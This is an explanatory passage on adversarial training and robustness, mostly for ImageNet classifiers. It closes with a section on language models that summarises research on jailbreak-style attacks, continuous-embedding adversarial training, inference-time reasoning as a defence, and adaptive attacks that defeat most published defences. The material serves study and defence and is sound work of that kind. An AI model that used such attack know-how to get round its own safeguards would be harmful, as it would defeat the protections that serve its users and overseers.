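Even if people are robust, a learning algorithm may not be able to match them from a given set of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* argues that this can happen even when a robust classifier exists and ordinary classifiers generalise well. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of problems that meet both conditions. Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and the label is the sign of a single input coordinate, so a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Human vision is therefore evidence against a large irreducible error, but it doesn't establish that 50,000 small photographs are enough to learn a robust classifier.

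## Larger images, other perturbations and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The usual next test is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks normally receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image instead of 3,072. Researchers usually halve the radius for ImageNet, to ε = 4/255. Generated images, which gave DeepMind its largest gain of 2021, raised robust accuracy by six to nine points on CIFAR-10 but only from 44.44% to 45.30% on ImageNet.

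### Five million generated images

For the ImageNet experiment, Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 200 epochs with plain adversarial training. They drew five million images from a DDPM trained on ImageNet and used them for a fifth of each batch. Clean accuracy was almost the same without the generated images (68.74%) as with them (68.78%).

They suspected a lack of capacity, since a smaller ResNet-50 had gained even less. A shorter run suggests another reason, which is that the generated images had less overfitting to prevent. Preventing overfitting was the main way a large generated set had helped on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, the ResNet-152 had 40.04% robust accuracy without generated images and 42.31% with them, a gain of 2.27 points. Doubling the training length added 4.40 points without generated images and 2.99 with them, and the ImageNet network trained without them was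 still improving at 200 epochs.

DeepMind also added relatively few generated images, about four for each ImageNet photograph, compared with 20 to 2,000 for each CIFAR-10 photograph. It did not vary the quality of the generated ImageNet images, so the effect of using better ones is unknown. The idea that ImageNet already has enough data is less convincing, because it has 26 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but only about 1,280 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

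In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more synthetic data and a larger network to reach 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, 26 points above DeepMind's result. The training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, and they had to change the training strategy to control the oscillations. They credit the result to synthetic data and model size together, so the 26-point difference doesn't show how much the generated images alone contributed.

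### A billion web photographs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used real photographs instead. Their largest training set, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion images from the web, each with a caption but no class label. DeepMind had guessed missing labels in 2019, but Wang and colleagues used the captions directly. They did this with the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with descriptions. The encoder, which is kept fixed during training, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network is trained to produce a similar list for the matching image, even after an attacker has perturbed the image to make the two lists differ.

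Ten PGD steps per image would have taken far too much computation at this scale, so the team split the training into two stages. In the first, which was much longer, the network trained on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less and attacked with only one or two PGD steps. In the second, it trained on far fewer images, at full size and attacked with three steps. For a small transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Without the second stage, the same network had 39.3% robust accuracy instead of 52.5%.

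The table shows how robust accuracy, measured with 20-step PGD rather than AutoAttack, rose with scale. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size, and each larger dataset was used in addition to ImageNet.

| Network | Added photographs | Images processed | Relative computation | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.3 billion | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 0.3 billion | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
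| ViT-H/14 | None | 0.3 billion | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million | 0.3 billion | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million | 0.8 billion | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 13 million | 0.8 billion | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only one pair of rows changes the number of different photographs while keeping the network and the number of images processed the same. In that pair, adding the 13 million photographs of ImageNet-21K raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Training longer on them added another 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 on the larger set, so the larger network helped little without more data. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling law, under which network size and the amount of data should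 increase together.

Robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points between the first row and the last, with 77 times the computation, or about 2.5 points per doubling. On CIFAR-10, the last sevenfold increase in computation for a Wide ResNet had added only about 2.1 points in total. The ImageNet runs had new photographs to train on and started further below any ceiling on accuracy, so the faster rate may not last. Wang and colleagues saw no saturation up to 5.12 billion images.

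Wang and colleagues' final network, a ViT-g with a billion weights, had 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier network in their comparison, a Swin-L, had 78.9% and 59.6%, but used about a twelfth of the computation. Wu and colleagues' 71.54% is slightly higher, but Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, where sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, so the two results are best treated as equal.

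These networks are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* compares 30 robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures, and finds that the robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on clean images on average. The ordinary networks used an older training recipe, so the real gap is probably larger. The most accurate of the 30 reached about 81.5%, below Wang and colleagues' 83.9%, while the best ordinary network on record has 91.0%. Scale has improved both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10.

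### Perturbations outside the training ball

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks against attacks not used in training. All the networks below were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. The ℓ2 attacks could change an image by a Euclidean length of at most 2, and the ℓ1 attacks could make changes whose absolute values summed to at most 75.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
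| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same, tested on 320-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, web-scale training | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Robustness to one norm partly carries over to the others, and the web-scale network gained slightly more on the two unseen norms than on the one it trained for. Some of the improvement may come from image size. The third row is the same design as the second, tested on larger images, and its ℓ2 accuracy is nine points higher. Larger images have more pixels, so an attacker's ℓ2 budget of 2, spread evenly, allows a change of about 1.3 brightness levels per value at 224 pixels and 0.9 at 320. The web-scale network's last round of training used 336-pixel images, so the third row is the right comparison. The network still gains 14.2 points over that row for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1.

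All three threat models involve small changes to individual pixel values rather than movement of the whole image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave little protection against small rotations and shifts. A one-pixel shift can change thousands of values by far more than 8/255, so the training objective does not reward resistance to it.

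The evidence on common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog is more favourable. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images when the radius was chosen for that purpose. It also did better than adding Gaussian noise to the training images, a respectable baseline that tends to overfit to the noise level used in training. They got further improvements by using a learned estimate of how different two images look to measure the size of a perturbation. The gains added to those from augmentation methods such as AugMix. The best radius for corruptions may differ from the best radius for accuracy under attack, so these results don't guarantee that the networks at the top of RobustBench handle fog well.

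*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks with changes of structure but not with changes of colour. It also compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate was 3.2% lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4% lower with ten times as many weights. These are correlations across existing models, which differ in much besides size, but they give little reason to expect that adding ordinary data will produce robustness by itself.

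### Whether the small ball resembles a real attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised the more basic objection that few real attackers would be restricted to a small ball. Papers on defences usually cited security as their purpose, but Gilmer and colleagues argued that most of them studied an abstract game unconnected to any particular security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. A spammer writes whatever gets through the filter rather than making imperceptible changes to a given email. Someone uploading a pirated film can crop it or add a border, since viewers will put up with visible changes.

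An attacker who may submit any image can also look for one that the classifier already gets wrong. DeepMind's 2020 network misclassified 8.9% of unmodified test images, so such an attacker would need to try about 11 images on average. The attacker would need about 25 against an ordinary network with 96% clean accuracy, so adversarial training made the system easier to fool in this way.

The usual reply is that robustness within the small ball is a minimum requirement. Almost any attacker who can edit an image digitally can make changes this small, so a classifier that fails inside the ball fails against stronger attackers too. The ball also has an exact definition, so researchers can use a standard attack to refute a false claim of robustness, which would be much harder if the claim covered "any change that keeps the meaning".

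This reply justifies using the ball to reject defences, but it gives much weaker support to using it to measure progress, as the leaderboards do. A classifier that goes from 66% to 74% inside the ball has improved on the minimum requirement, but separate tests are needed to show whether it has improved against attackers who aren't limited to it.

### DeepMind's attempts at wider changes

Some of the same DeepMind researchers had raised this concern themselves. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing With Disentangled Representations*, kept the min-max form of adversarial training but replaced the ball with changes that a generator had learned from photographs. A StyleGAN produces an image from a code, and different parts of that code control different aspects of the picture. If u is the part that determines the label and v is the rest,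 the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over v of L(θ, G(u, v), y) ]

where G is the generator. For a classifier that detects smiles, u keeps the smile, and the attacker may change v to add make-up or alter the skin tone. In practice, the attacker takes v from other images, hence the word "mixing". The method lowered the error rate of a smile detector by 21%, which would turn an error of 10% into one of 7.9%. It helped by breaking spurious correlations, for instance when a classifier has learned to associate a label with a skin tone.

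The approach depends on the generator. Training doesn't cover changes that the StyleGAN can't produce, and if u and v are not cleanly separated, the attacker can change the true label. DeepMind's 2021 paper on generated data noted that methods of this kind had not improved robustness to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. Robustness therefore transferred poorly in both directions between meaningful changes and small pixel changes.

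Calian and colleagues (2021) introduced AdversarialAugment in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. It builds on DeepAugment, which randomly changes the weights of a network that normally outputs a slightly processed copy of an image, then trains the classifier on the distorted copies. AdversarialAugment instead searches for the weight changes that harm the classifier most. Because one change to the weights affects the whole picture, the results look more like blur or a colour cast than like adversarial noise. The classifiers both improved on the best previous results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with common corruptions, and became more robust to worst-case ℓp perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

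### Robust classifiers and human judgement

If adversarial training made networks categorize images as people do, the networks should also be robust to other changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. They searched the inputs of a BigGAN to find images that one network confidently assigned to one class and another network to a different class, such as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image.

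On images designed to make two of the four networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The two networks give opposite answers on every such image, so one of them must agree with any given person, and the average over all four has to be 50%. The scores can therefore only show whether some networks match people better than others, and none stood out. The Swin-L was no closer to human judgement than the ResNet-101, although it was 20 points more robust under AutoAttack.

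A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Robust networks therefore have a good deal in common with human vision, but progress on the leaderboard seems to be a poor guide to how similar the two are.

### Language models

Several assumptions behind the CIFAR-10 work do not hold for language models. An attacker usually writes a prompt to make the model ignore its instructions or produce something it should refuse. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The attacker can also write any text at all, as Gilmer and colleagues had described for spam. Many prompts have no single correct answer, so researchers count how often an attack succeeds according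 to some judge.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) avoided the last problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by working mostly with classification tasks such as spam detection. They tested model families with sizes from millions to more than ten billion weights. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given robustness. The image work showed roughly the same pattern.

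For DeepMind's CIFAR-10 classifiers, giving the attack more steps soon stopped making a difference, so a single AutoAttack figure is informative. Attacks on language models kept succeeding more often as they received more computation, even when the models were adversarially trained. A robustness figure for a language model is therefore incomplete without how much computation the attacker used. In all the models studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders gained by using it for adversarial training, although the trends did not rule out defenders eventually gaining the advantage with larger models.

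A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it, so training can use something like the ball of small perturbations used for images. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed these numbers within a small radius during training, much as Mądry and colleagues had perturbed pixels. This took far less computation than searching for harmful text, and it made models with two to seven billion weights more robust to attacks that used real text. The radius means less than it does for images, because most points in the ball correspond to no text and many harmful prompts lie far outside it.

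Giving a reasoning model more computation when it is used can help defend it against attacks. The image classifiers in DeepMind's experiments lacked this defence because they did a fixed amount of work per image. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested it in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation to reason before they answered. In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training for the task. The exceptions included requests where it was unclear what the rules allowed, which more reasoning can hardly resolve.

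Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, provided the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because it gave the attacker more text in which something could go wrong.

Weak attacks also make defences for language models look more robust than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. AutoAttack could expose such overestimates in image classifiers with one fixed set of attacks because researchers had agreed on a ball of permitted changes to each image. Language models have no agreed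 set of permitted changes, so evaluators have to design new attacks for each defence.
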